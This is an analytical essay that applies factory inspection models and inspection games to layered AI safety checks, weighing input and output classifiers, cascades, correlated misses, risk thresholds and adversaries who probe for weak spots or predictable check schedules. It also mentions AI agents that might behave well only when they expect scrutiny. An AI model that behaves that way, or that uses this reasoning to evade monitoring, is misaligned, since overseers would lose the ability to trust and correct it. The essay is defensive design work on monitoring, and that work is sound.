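The value of *M* depends on the later checks. Suppose that repair costs 10 now, that the next test catches 90% of defects at a repair cost of 20 each, and that a defect reaching a customer costs 1,000. Passing a defect on then costs 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 118 on average, so the cut-off probability is 10/118, or 8.5%. Without the next test, *M* is 1,000 and the cut-off falls to 1%, so a manager who removes that test has to make the earlier one much stricter. The same suspicious measurement is also less likely to indicate a real defect if earlier checks have already removed most of the bad items. A manager therefore has to choose the placement and the thresholds together.

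Van Volsem, Dullaert and Van Landeghem (2004), in *An Evolutionary Algorithm and Discrete Event Simulation for Optimizing Inspection Strategies*, used simulation to choose inspection locations and limits together. Their program kept 50 candidate plans at a time, estimated the cost of each over 50 simulated batches, and combined parts of existing plans into new ones, favouring the cheaper plans. They wrote that they knew of no earlier attempt to do this, although Chevalier and Wein had published one seven years before. The simulated inspections make no errors, but a formula was still impractical because the defect rate at each stage depends on the choices made upstream.

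### The Hewlett-Packard boards

The plant, in Andover, Massachusetts, made about 50 types of circuit board and put every board through all three tests. Its managers estimated that inspection made up about half of total manufacturing cost, and they vaguely felt that the plant tested too much. They had no systematic method for setting the limits, so how they were set depended heavily on the engineer in charge.

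The engineers had noticed that about 55% of the components rejected by the in-circuit test were good, but this alone doesn't prove that the limits were too strict. Under the threshold rule with a cut-off of 10%, the factory would be right to reject components right at the limit even though nine out of ten of them would be good. The factory would have a better reason to change the limits if different ones could reduce false alarms without letting more defects through.

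To find better limits, Chevalier and Wein needed to know how much the measurements varied from error alone. At their request, the plant measured 79 components on each of ten boards, ten times on each of three machines, nearly 24,000 measurements in all. For the four inductors, the measurement error varied more than the components did, so the test couldn't separate good ones from bad ones. Chevalier and Wein considered a test reliable if the standard deviation of the true values was more than three times that of the error, and the tests for 50 of the 79 components met this standard. They concluded that the plant should stop testing some of the other 29 or devise new tests for them.

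But even this experiment was too small to estimate the variances accurately enough for the threshold rule. The estimates could be off by about 50% in either direction, and the rule's limits are very sensitive to them. If the estimated standard deviation of the error were only 11% too high, a limit meant to fall where a component has a 90% chance of being good would fall where the chance is between 20% and 40%. Chevalier and Wein therefore used a simpler limit, the point at which a component is as likely to be good as bad. They estimated that this would cut the cost of the in-circuit test by roughly 5% for the one board type they analysed.

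They studied placement separately, using three other board types and keeping the plant's old limits. Three tests allowed only eight plans per board type, so they could compare all eight.

| Board type | Tests in use | Proposed tests | Estimated reduction in inspection cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All three | In-circuit and system | 20% |
| 2 | All three | Functional only | 23% |
| 3 | All three | Functional and system | 6.5% |

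Inspection made up about half of the manufacturing cost, so the largest saving would be 11% to 12% of manufacturing cost. In their conclusion, Chevalier and Wein give the savings as 10% to 20%, which doesn't quite match the three figures. The proposals differ because the boards had different faults, so no single rule about which test to drop would have produced all three. Only the plan for board type 2 skips the system test, and that board had the fewest defects that showed up there.

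These savings were calculated rather than measured, and they depend on each engineer's estimate of the share of incoming defects that the test should catch. The plant's records provided the number of defects found at each test, and Chevalier and Wein counted every failure during the warranty period as an escape.

The Hewlett-Packard plant adopted the simpler limits for some key tests and used the model to compare plans for new board types. As a result, it dropped the in-circuit test for some boards, although managers had been inclined to use that test more and to drop functional tests. The engineers believed that the changes saved a lot of money, but they couldn't separate the model's effect on costs or on failures in the field from other influences. After about two years, new products had made the model obsolete, and nobody at the plant had the skills to update it. Chevalier and Wein suspected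 that even if they had been able to calculate the optimal limits, the plant wouldn't have used them because the calculation was so complex.

The case is good evidence that a factory can test too much and that the best placement of tests differs between products, but much weaker evidence of how large the savings are.

### Data from one policy only

A lack of data was a more basic obstacle than the imprecise measurements, as Chevalier and Wein had foreseen. To find the best combination of placement and limits, they needed to know how each test would perform under every possible upstream policy. Changing an earlier test changes how many defects the boards reaching later tests have and how far their components are out of tolerance. The plant had always used one policy, so its records covered only the mix of boards that policy produced. Collecting the missing data would probably have required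 experiments under each possible policy.

Instead, guided by the engineers' experience, they assumed that the number of false alarms at each test was fixed and that the number of missed defects was proportional to the number that arrived. So a test that had been missing 20% of the defects reaching it would still miss 20% if the plant removed the test before it.

An invented example shows how large this error can be. Suppose a chat service has an input check and an output check, and its traffic contains 1,000 potential defects. The input check catches 900, and the output check catches 60 of the remaining 100, so the output check's logged catch rate is 60%. If the operator removes the input check, the output check also receives the 900 mostly obvious defects that the input check used to stop. If it catches 95% of those, it catches 855 + 60 = 915 defects in all, or 91.5%. An operator who relied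 on the logged rate would expect 400 defects to escape, but only 85 would.

The Hewlett-Packard estimates may contain the same error. Dropping an early test would have saved more than Chevalier and Wein calculated if the defects it caught were also the easiest for later tests to find, and less if they were harder than average for those tests to find. Data from a single policy can't show which is true.

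A factory that has only ever inspected at the end has even less information, because it has to work out from the finished products which stage caused the defects. Emadi shows that the earlier a stage is, the less information the final result contains about it. In one of Emadi's examples, a factory tests 10,000 finished wafers from a 50-stage semiconductor process. If each stage preserves 85% of the information about the earlier ones, the factory can detect the effect of a stage up to about 47 steps before the end, so it needs at least one intermediate inspection. If each stage preserves 90%, the limit is 72 steps and final testing is enough. Beyond the limit, the number of finished products needed grows exponentially with the distance, so collecting more data of this kind soon becomes impractical.

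Most factories also have some way of counting the defects they missed. According to Mandroli and colleagues, researchers in the field commonly assume that customers judge a product's quality perfectly, and the Hewlett-Packard plant could at least count its warranty repairs. An AI company can't rely on users to report harmful answers, because a user who wanted one has no reason to report it.

In another respect, an AI company can get the missing data more easily than a circuit board factory. A board that fails a test is repaired before the next test, but text can be copied, so every check can run on the same version. The company can take a sample of requests, generate an answer to each one without delivering it, and run every check on all of them, including requests that the input check would have blocked. If people then label the defects, the company can calculate from this sample what any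 combination of checks would have caught.

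## A worked calculation for a chat model

Suppose a chat service receives one million requests, 100 of which would lead the model to write a harmful answer without checks. Generating an answer takes 1 unit of compute. An input check takes 0.02 units per request, catches 60% of the harmful cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. An output check takes 0.10 units per answer, catches 90% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest. The service refuses every request that either check flags. These figures are invented but realistic in size. The two checks together add about 12% to the compute used, while the pair that Sharma and colleagues tested in 2025 added 23.7%.

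The operator could also use a cascade, in which a cheap check examines everything and sends only suspicious cases to a more expensive one. Here a screen costing 0.02 units runs on every finished answer and flags 98% of the harmful ones and 5% of the rest. The output check then runs only on the flagged answers and determines which to refuse.

| Plan | Compute (units) | Escapes | Wrongful refusals |
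|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 1,000,000 | 100 | 0 |
| Input check only | 1,018,940 | 40 | 1,000 |
| Output check only | 1,100,000 | 10 | 500 |
| Both checks | 1,118,834 | 4 | 1,499 |
| Cascade | 1,025,009 | 11.8 | 25 |

With both checks, the input check reads all the requests, using 20,000 units. It flags 60 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones, so the model generates only 998,940 answers. The output check reads these using 99,894 units, catches 36 of the 40 remaining harmful answers and wrongly flags another 499 harmless ones. In the cascade, the screen flags 98 harmful answers and the output check catches 90% of them, or 88.2. Both calculations assume the checks' errors are independent.

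### What stopping early saves

The input check blocks 1,060 requests, which saves 1,060 units of generation, but running the check uses 20,000 units. Only 60 of the saved units would have gone into harmful answers. The other 1,000 would have gone into answering harmless requests, so they hardly count as savings.

Early checks in the factory examples saved work on defective items, but here only one request in 10,000 is harmful, so there is almost no such work to save. The input check would recover its computing cost only if generation cost about 19 times as much. A long agent task might well cost that much, but most of the saving would still come from refusing harmless tasks, so an input check has to be justified by the harmful requests it catches.

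Only 60 of the input check's 1,060 flags are correct, or about 6%. When the output check runs alone, 90 of its 590 flags are correct, or about 15%. When it runs after the input check, only 7% of its flags are correct.

This problem doesn't show up in a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases. *SITO* (Tuzhykov, 2026), a commissioned test of a commercial text-safety service, used sets of this kind. On English messages about social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access), the service caught 92.5% of the harmful cases and wrongly flagged 4.3% of the harmless ones, and 95.7% of its flags were correct. Tuzhykov calculated that if only 1% of messages were harmful, the share of correct flags could be as low as 8.3%. If one message in 10,000 were harmful, about one flag in 470 would be correct at the same error rates.

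Small test sets also can't confirm a false-positive rate as low as 0.1%. For three of the six kinds of harm, the service flagged none of the roughly 115 harmless English messages, but the 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate reached 3.2%. An operator would need about 3,800 harmless messages with no false alarms to bring the upper limit down to 0.1% by the same method.

### When a second check is worth adding

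Adding the input check to the output check prevents six escapes, but it uses 18,834 more units of computing and causes about 1,000 more wrongful refusals. If the lost goodwill from each wrongful refusal counts as 10 units, the total is about 28,800 units, or 4,800 per escape prevented. The operator should add the input check if an escape does more harm than that. If each wrongful refusal counts as 100 units instead, the break-even point rises to 19,800.

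The same calculation works for any added check. Let *p* be the base rate, *c* the share of all defects that only the new check catches, and *H* the harm done by an escape. Let *k* be the check's net computing cost per request, *f* the number of extra wrongful refusals per request and *R* the cost of each. The check is worth adding when

*pcH* > *k* + *fR*.

This is Deming's break-even rule, adjusted for missed defects and false alarms. In the example, the input check catches 60% of harmful requests, but *c* is only 6% because the output check would have caught most of them anyway.

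The value of *c* depends on how often the two checks miss the same cases. If the input check catches only harmful requests that the output check would also catch, ten defects still escape and the input check adds nothing, however little it costs to run. At the other extreme, it might catch all ten that the output check misses.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a formula for the cases in between. If two checks miss shares *m₁* and *m₂* of the defects, and their misses have a correlation of *ρ*, the share that both miss is

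*m₁m₂* + *ρ*√(*m₁*(1 − *m₁*)*m₂*(1 − *m₂*)).

If the misses are independent, *ρ* is zero and the second term disappears. In the example, *m₁* is 0.4 and *m₂* is 0.1, so the formula gives 0.04 + 0.147*ρ*.

| Correlation between misses | Escapes with both checks | Escapes prevented by adding the input check | Break-even harm per escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 4,800 |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 6,400 |
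| 0.2 | 6.9 | 3.1 | 9,400 |
| 0.3 | 8.4 | 1.6 | 18,100 |
| 0.41 | 10.0 | 0 | None |

The correlation can't go above 0.41 here, because the input check misses four times as many defects as the output check. A correlation that looks moderate can therefore mean the second check is useless. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that a second check always helps if it blocks anything the first lets through, but the benefit may be too small to cover its cost.

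Misses can overlap even when two checks have nothing in common, because some defects are hard for any check to find. In Tuzhykov's test, the service missed 5% of harmful messages written by perpetrators, 10% of those from current victims and 36% of reports by third parties, or 8.9% overall. If an operator added a second service with the same three miss rates, and the two made their errors independently within each group, 1.6% of harmful messages would get past both. That is about twice the 0.8% obtained by multiplying the overall rates. About three quarters of these shared misses would be third-party reports.

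The combined miss rate also depends on which kinds of check are used together. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested checks on 560 dangerous agent actions that had not been adapted to evade them. A set of fixed rules missed 13.4% and a language model missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. But two language models that each missed 10.5% missed 5.2% together, instead of the expected 1.1%. Adding rules reduced the rule set's own miss rate by a fifth, but any three of the four language models tested already caught everything the new rules added. An operator who compared the rule sets only by their own miss rates would have chosen the larger set, even though the extra rules made no difference to the whole system.

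*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar complaint that everyone recommends layered defences but nobody says what a layer is worth. Layers can look almost perfect if their failures are assumed to be independent. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which the chance that all layers fail together is one in ten billion. *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (2024) starts from a system that fails 22% of the time and projects that repeated checks could reduce failures to one in a trillion, at 41 times the cost of an unchecked answer. Such a projection holds only while each extra check finds some of the remaining defects. If one harmful answer in a thousand fooled every check, the operator could never catch more than 99.9% of them, however many checks it ran.

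### What the cascade saves

Compared with running the output check on every answer, the cascade saves about 75,000 units and lets through 1.8 more defects. Leaving refusals aside, it is therefore the better choice unless an escaped defect costs more than about 41,700 units. The cascade may also reduce wrongful refusals from 500 to 25, because the output check sees only a twentieth of the harmless answers. At 10 units per refusal, that reduction would raise the break-even point to 44,300 units. But if the screen flags the same harmless answers that the output check would wrongly flag, there could still be as many as 500 wrongful refusals.

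In a cascade, fewer defects escape when the two checks miss the same ones. Both checks have to flag an answer to block it, so a defect escapes if either misses it. The screen misses two harmful answers and the output check would miss ten. If the two are among the ten, ten escape, the same as without the screen; if neither is, twelve escape. When either check can block an answer on its own, a defect escapes only if both miss it, so it helps if they miss different ones. The case for the cascade therefore depends much less on independence than the case for the input check does.

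The cascade saves money because its screen is cheap and flags few answers. Checking costs an average of 0.02 + 5% × 0.10 = 0.025 units per answer, compared with 0.10 for the output check alone. *COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) describes a cascade whose first check passes only uncertain cases to a larger model. The first check settled 123 of 130 test queries on its own, but it took 38.9 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, while the larger model took 21.8 milliseconds on a specialised chip. The cascade therefore reduced the load on the specialised chip, but users would have waited less if every query had gone straight to the larger model.

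### Other base rates and harm costs

The cost of checking depends mainly on the harmless traffic, so it hardly changes when harmful requests become rarer. But a check can then prevent fewer escapes, so a base rate ten times lower raises every break-even point about tenfold. The table assumes independent errors and a cost of 10 units per wrongful refusal.

| Harmful cases per million requests | Harm per escape above which the cascade beats no check | … above which the input check is worth adding to the output check | … above which checking every answer beats the cascade |
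|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28,600 | 482,000 | 4,430,000 |
| 10 | 2,860 | 48,100 | 443,000 |
| 100 | 286 | 4,800 | 44,300 |
| 1,000 | 29 | 470 | 4,430 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 37 | 438 |

These comparisons cover only two plans at a time, and another plan may be better than both. For instance, the operator could run the input check before the cascade. At 100 harmful cases per million, this plan uses 1,043,917 units of computing, lets 4.7 defects escape and causes 1,025 wrongful refusals. It uses less computing than the output check alone and lets fewer than half as many defects escape.

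With this plan included, running no check is cheapest if an escape costs less than 286 units, and the cascade alone is cheapest from 286 to about 4,100. The input check followed by the cascade is cheapest from there to about 111,000 units, and the input check followed by a full output check is cheapest above that. Neither the input check nor the full output check is ever cheapest on its own. If the input check catches nothing new, however, the cheapest plan never includes it. The cascade is then cheapest up to 44,300 units, and above that it is cheapest to run the output check on every answer.

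### Putting a price on a catastrophe

If one unit is worth one cent and 100 cases per million are harmful, adding the input check to the output check is worth the cost when an escape does at least $48 of harm. An operator can estimate the cost of everyday harms, such as wrong advice about a refund, from complaints and compensation. The cost of a rare catastrophe is much harder to estimate, because the operator needs to know both the damage and the chance that one escaped answer leads to it.

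The operator can avoid this problem by working out how likely a catastrophe would have to be for the input check to be worth its cost. Laws in California and New York define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage. If an escape could lead to a $1 billion loss, the check is worth its cost when the chance of that loss is higher than about one in 21 million. The operator can then judge whether the chance is above that level without needing an exact price.

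Researchers who estimate a price usually split it into parts. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) multiply the number of attacks per year by the chance that each succeeds and the average damage from a success. For cyberattacks, they start from an estimate of $500 billion in annual damage worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. For biological attacks, they judged the evidence too thin to give any figure.

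Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, did give one. The calculation covers individuals or very small groups who try to start an epidemic with an engineered virus. It multiplies the number of people in groups with different levels of training by:

- the share who could make a virus
- the share whom the authorities would not stop
- the share who would try in a given year
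- the chance that the virus spreads
- the number of deaths if it does

Righetti estimated that, without added safeguards, AI able to coach people through the laboratory work and the planning would raise the annual chance of such an epidemic from 0.15% to about 1%. On average, this would cause 12,000 more deaths a year. At $8.75 million per death, the extra harm would be about $100 billion a year. Governments routinely use such values to decide how much to spend on safety. For example, the US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* set a value of $9.6 million.

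To get a price per escape, the operator also has to know how many dangerous answers would cause this harm. Suppose there were one million a year among a trillion requests, or one in a million. The harm would then average $100,000 per dangerous answer. At that base rate, adding the input check to the output check breaks even at about $4,800 per escape, and checking every answer instead of using the cascade breaks even at about $44,300. Both changes would therefore be worthwhile, though neither would be if the harm were a hundred times smaller.

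An error of that size is quite possible. Righetti's 90% interval for deaths per year with the AI coach runs from 1,200 to 305,000. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and experts for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%.

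The same people predicted the results of an experiment in which novices tried three laboratory tasks with help from mid-2025 AI models. The median forecast was that 27% would complete all three, but only 5.2% did, slightly fewer than in the group without AI. After learning this, the respondents who answered a second survey lowered their median estimate of the outbreak risk from 0.3% to 0.2%. Novices using more capable models could do better, so the result is not a good reason to assume the risk is small now.

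Estimates also depend on what counts as a catastrophe. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert gave a 0.3% annual chance of a human-caused epidemic killing 100,000 people, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained certain abilities. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of those risks, they put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because the second survey covered a longer period and many other risks, and its examples of catastrophe included losses above $100 billion.

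An average can also hide how much of the expected harm comes from the worst cases. Righetti compared several estimates of how many people a deliberate epidemic would kill, most of which averaged between 1 million and 4.5 million. Leaving out epidemics with more than 100 million deaths lowered this range to 0.4 million to 1.1 million. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) notes the same problem for cyberattacks and suggests that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a certain amount.

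### Setting a maximum escape rate

An operator can set a maximum escape rate instead of putting a price on harm, then choose the cheapest plan that meets the limit, as in some of the early factory models. In the example with 100 harmful cases per million requests, the cascade meets a limit of 12 escapes per million. A limit of five requires adding the input check to the cascade, and a limit of four requires the input check and a full output check. None of the plans gets below four.

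Other industries set such limits for dangerous accidents. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes a US aviation rule that failures preventing safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider the risk that a plant kills a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. In systems with two limits, operators commonly have to reduce a risk between them until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth. An AI company could likewise set a fixed maximum escape rate and use a cost comparison to decide on any further checks.

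A limit on escapes still implies a value for preventing each one. Moving from 4.7 escapes per million to four costs about 80,000 units, or 111,000 per escape prevented. An operator who chooses a limit of four over a limit of five in effect values preventing an escape at 111,000 units or more.

Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries. Regulators have rarely set them by comparing costs and benefits. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the accepted annual probability ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Some limits are deliberately stricter for large accidents. Under a Dutch nuclear rule, an accident with ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times less likely, whereas keeping expected deaths constant would require it to be only ten times less likely. An operator that shares this aversion to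 large disasters should give a possible catastrophe more weight than its expected harm suggests.

The limit can also come from a ceiling on total harm. Anterola and colleagues roughly estimated that giving the public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add $68 billion a year in cyber damage. To keep the added damage below $1 billion a year, safeguards would have to reduce effective exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. If checks alone had to do this in the example, only 1.5 of the 100 harmful cases could escape, and every plan lets through far more. The estimate depends on assumed values that Anterola and colleagues call illustrative, and it leaves out the use of AI for defence.

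AI companies don't always state testable risk limits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores xAI's framework 0% for expressing its risk tolerance fully in numbers. The framework refers to a "non-trivial risk" of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but gives no probability. Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk limits inform decisions about AI without settling them, because risk estimates are unreliable and companies have an incentive to make them low.

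An escape rate is easier to measure than the risk of a catastrophe, but measuring a low rate requires a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below four per million, reviewers would have to read about 750,000 randomly chosen conversations and find no escapes. They would also have to be able to recognise any escape they read. The operator could instead estimate the rate by multiplying the base rate by the share of defects that each check misses, but the estimate would be too low if the checks tend to miss the same defects.

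## Inspection theory when someone is trying to get past the checks

The factory models assume that the inspection plan doesn't affect the defect rate. Testing one part of a circuit board more often doesn't move bad solder joints to another part. But some users of an AI system change their behaviour in response to the checks, so a check's catch rate depends partly on what those users do.

Mathematicians began to study inspections that someone is trying to evade in the early 1960s, when the US government wanted to know how to verify arms treaties. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) considers an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items, such as products from an assembly line under a treaty limiting weapons production. It drops ordinary sampling theory's assumption that nobody has tampered with the items to make a violation harder to find.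 *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later work, including applications to auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

### Ticket inspectors and fare dodgers

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, explains the basic game with ticket checks on Munich's public transport. The inspector decides whether to check a passenger, and the passenger decides whether to pay. If inspectors checked everybody, everybody would pay and the checks would waste money, but if they checked nobody, nobody would pay. The game therefore has an equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing only their own) only when both players choose at random.

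In equilibrium, the probability of a check is the fare divided by the fine. For example, if the fare is €3 and the fine is €60, inspectors check 5% of passengers. A fare dodger then pays an average of 5% × €60 = €3, the same as an honest passenger. The share of passengers who dodge is the cost of one check divided by the fine. If a check costs €1.50, 2.5% of passengers dodge, and the fines exactly cover the cost of checking.

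Avenhaus found that Munich's real figures roughly fitted the first formula, but the city treasurer complained in 1997 that inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. One reason Avenhaus gives is that habitual dodgers often recognised the inspectors before the check. Random inspection doesn't work if the people being inspected can tell when a check is coming.

A treaty inspector wants to prevent violations altogether, which requires a high enough catch rate. If the inspected party gains *d* from an undetected violation and loses *b* from a detected one, it has no reason to cheat when the catch rate is above *d*/(*b* + *d*). This condition is hard to meet for an AI company whose only penalty is closing an account. If a harmful answer is worth 99 times as much to the user as the account, the catch rate has to exceed 99%.

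A heavier penalty doesn't always reduce violations, either. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a game in which a second model decides whether to audit the answers of a language model in training. In equilibrium, a heavier penalty lowers the audit rate but leaves the rate of bad answers unchanged, because that rate depends on the auditor's payoffs. Agarwal and colleagues therefore adjusted the rewards of both models during training, which reduced hallucinations in a programming task by up to 52%.

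### One check and two routes

Suppose an opponent can cause 9 units of harm through route A or 3 through route B. The operator has one perfect check, which can cover only one route at a time. The opponent knows how often the check covers each route, but not which route it is covering at the time of an attempt. The table shows the average harm per attempt.

| Share of the time the check covers A | Harm by route A | Harm by route B | Harm if the opponent picks the better route |
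|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| **75%** | **2.25** | **2.25** | **2.25** |
| 90% | 0.9 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 100% | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Always checking route A, the more dangerous one, concedes 3, because the opponent uses the other route. Checking A three quarters of the time concedes 2.25 on either route. Whenever one route offers the opponent more than the other, the operator can reduce the opponent's best result by moving some checking to that route, so the best plan makes the two routes equally attractive.

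No other plan guarantees average harm below 2.25, because an opponent can use A a quarter of the time and B the rest. This does average harm of ¾ × 3 = 2.25 when the check is on A and ¼ × 9 = 2.25 when it is on B.

The choice also has to be random each time. Checking A for three days and B on the fourth gives the right average, but an opponent who worked out the cycle would use A on the fourth day and do the full harm of 9.

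The same reasoning applies to more than two routes. *Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Fang and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with two guards and four targets. An attacker gains 1, 2, 4 or 10 by hitting an unguarded target and loses 1, 4, 4 or 5 by hitting a guarded one. The best plan guards the targets about 50%, 33%, 50% and 66% of the time, which brings the attacker's average gain at each to roughly zero. The second target gets less protection than the first, although it is worth more to the attacker, because failing there costs the attacker more. Some routes may need no protection. If a third route with a harm of 1 were added to the two-route example, the operator could ignore it because the opponent already does better elsewhere.

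Los Angeles airport has used a program based on such games to place road checkpoints since 2007, and the US air marshals have used another to assign officers to flights since 2009.

### Announcing the plan

In the two-route example, the opponent's gain equals the operator's loss. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues note in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) that the best plan in such games is the same whether or not the opponent sees it in advance. The operator could publish the 75% figure without losing anything, as long as it kept each random choice secret.

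Announcing an inspection plan can help when both sides prefer no violation to a detected one. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses an extended version of Dresher's game in which the inspected party can see when an inspection happens. In a game with two periods and one inspection, suppose the inspected party gains 1 from an undetected violation and the inspector loses 1. If the violation is detected, the inspected party loses 1 and the inspector loses 0.5, because the treaty has still failed.

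If neither side commits in advance, von Stengel's formulas have the inspector use the inspection in the first period with probability one third. The inspected party violates in that period with probability two thirds, and the inspector loses 0.67 on average. If the inspector instead announces the same one-third probability and is bound by it, the inspected party does equally well by waiting. It then violates only if the inspector has already used the inspection, and the inspector's average loss falls to 0.33.

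However, the inspector has to be unable to back out, because once the other side is behaving, an inspector would rather save the inspection for later. Avenhaus finds a similar effect when checks raise false alarms. If both sides choose freely, lawful behaviour can't last, because an inspector who expected it would stop checking to avoid false alarms. An inspector who always checks and announces a suitable false-alarm rate in advance can make lawful behaviour the equilibrium.

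An announcement would benefit an AI company by leading some opponents not to try. If the effort of each attempt in the two-route example reduced the opponent's gain by 2.5, an opponent who knew about the 75% plan would stay away, while one facing a permanent check on A would still gain 0.5 by using B. But a deterred opponent may go to another company. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that harmful operations are seldom limited to one platform and sometimes use several AI models. Deterrence can therefore reduce one company's escapes by more than it reduces total harm.

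### Average and worst-case catch rates

Suppose the operator's past records show that 90% of harmful attempts used route A. On those records, a permanent check on A would catch 90% of attempts, and the 75% plan would catch 70%. An operator who chose by average catch rate would therefore check only A. Once the opponent noticed, they would send every attempt through B, and the catch rate would fall to zero.

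The average catch rate can also fall without extra harm. If the operator adopts the 75% plan and the opponent responds by using A for a quarter of attempts, the catch rate drops from 70% to 37.5%. Average harm per attempt stays at 2.25 because more attempts now use the less harmful route.

Records made under such a plan show few attempts on A, so the operator might wrongly conclude that the check can move to B permanently. That would expose the operator to the full harm of 9, since the opponent was avoiding A only because of the check. The Hewlett-Packard plant also had data from only one inspection policy, but it had no opponent who would deliberately change the defects when the policy changed.

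Catch rates are misleading in the same way when a check covers every request but works better on some kinds than others. Suppose a check catches 99% of one kind of harmful request, which makes up 95% of a test set, and 40% of the rest. Its average catch rate is 96%, but it catches only 40% of the requests from an opponent who finds the weak spot. The worked calculation for a chat model used averages of this kind, so its escape figures hold only for users who don't search for weak spots. To protect against those who do, the operator should first improve the check on the kind of request with the highest miss rate multiplied by harm, even if that kind is rare in the test set.

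Opponents can also try more than once. If a check catches 90% of attempts and the misses are independent, someone who makes ten attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. In von Stengel's game, a detected violation ends the game, but a refusal doesn't prevent further attempts unless the operator also closes the account and can stop the user from opening another.

### Where the costly check should go

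An automated check that uses few resources can cover every route at once, so the operator only has to ration the more demanding second check or human reviewers' time. Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, propose dividing reviewers among fields such as coding, medicine and law with the methods used for airport patrols. They argue that the division should reflect the worst outcomes in each field instead of its average error rate. They also recommend assuming that opponents can observe the plan, since a plan that works against them will probably work against less informed opponents too. The main difficulty is estimating how much harm each route allows.

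The benefit of checking some unsuspicious conversations depends on how many there are, as an invented example shows. A simple first check sorts 12,000 conversations a day into 2,000 suspicious ones and 10,000 others, and a perfect second check can handle 2,000. A harmful request does harm of 9 if it is plain enough to look suspicious and 3 if it is vague enough not to. If the second check covers all the suspicious conversations, an attacker can send a vague request and do harm of 3. If it covers 1,375 suspicious conversations and 625 others, the expected harm is 2.81 for either kind of request. With a million unsuspicious conversations instead of 10,000, the best plan would only reduce the expected harm to 2.998.

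When most traffic looks harmless, applying a scarce check to a random sample of it does little to stop a single harmful request, but works better against people who need many. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calculates that an auditor with a 32% chance of finding a given fault in one audit has a 69% chance of finding it within three. In the example with a million unsuspicious conversations, the second check would be applied to about one in 1,500 of them, so a campaign that needed 1,000 harmful conversations would have roughly an even chance of having at least one checked. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends adding random audits to those triggered by an alarm, because AI agents might otherwise learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny. The operator can also use random samples to see what the first check is missing.

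Reviewers then have to decide how thoroughly to read each conversation. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* compares ways of dividing inspectors between two countries. The inspectors should concentrate on one country, chosen at random, if each extra hour of inspection adds more to the chance of detection than the last, and divide their time between both if each hour adds less. By the same logic, if a reviewer can spot a harmful plan only by reading an agent's whole log, reading a few randomly chosen logs in full is better than skimming them all.

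### How many users adapt

Most of the harmful traffic may come from people who don't seriously try to get past the checks. In that case, average catch rates describe the traffic well, and planning for a clever opponent can be a mistake. If users in the two-route example keep choosing A 90% of the time whatever the operator does, the expected loss per attempt is only 0.3 with a permanent check on A, compared with 2.25 under the 75% plan.

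Which plan is better for mixed traffic depends on the share of attempts that come from opponents who adapt and how much harm those opponents can do. If they do the same harm as everyone else, the 75% plan is better only when they make more than 72% of the attempts. That threshold falls to 2.5% if they do 100 times as much harm, and to 0.26% if they do 1,000 times as much. A few such opponents can therefore justify a plan that does worse against nearly everyone else, but only if they can do far more harm.

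Most evidence about who these users are comes from the companies. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) analyses 832 accounts the company banned for malicious cyber activity. About two thirds used AI to prepare attacks, for example to write malware, while 6.5% used it to move around inside a network they had already entered. The share Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six. The least skilled users used about 16 attack techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so a user's lack of skill no longer reliably indicates a simple attack.

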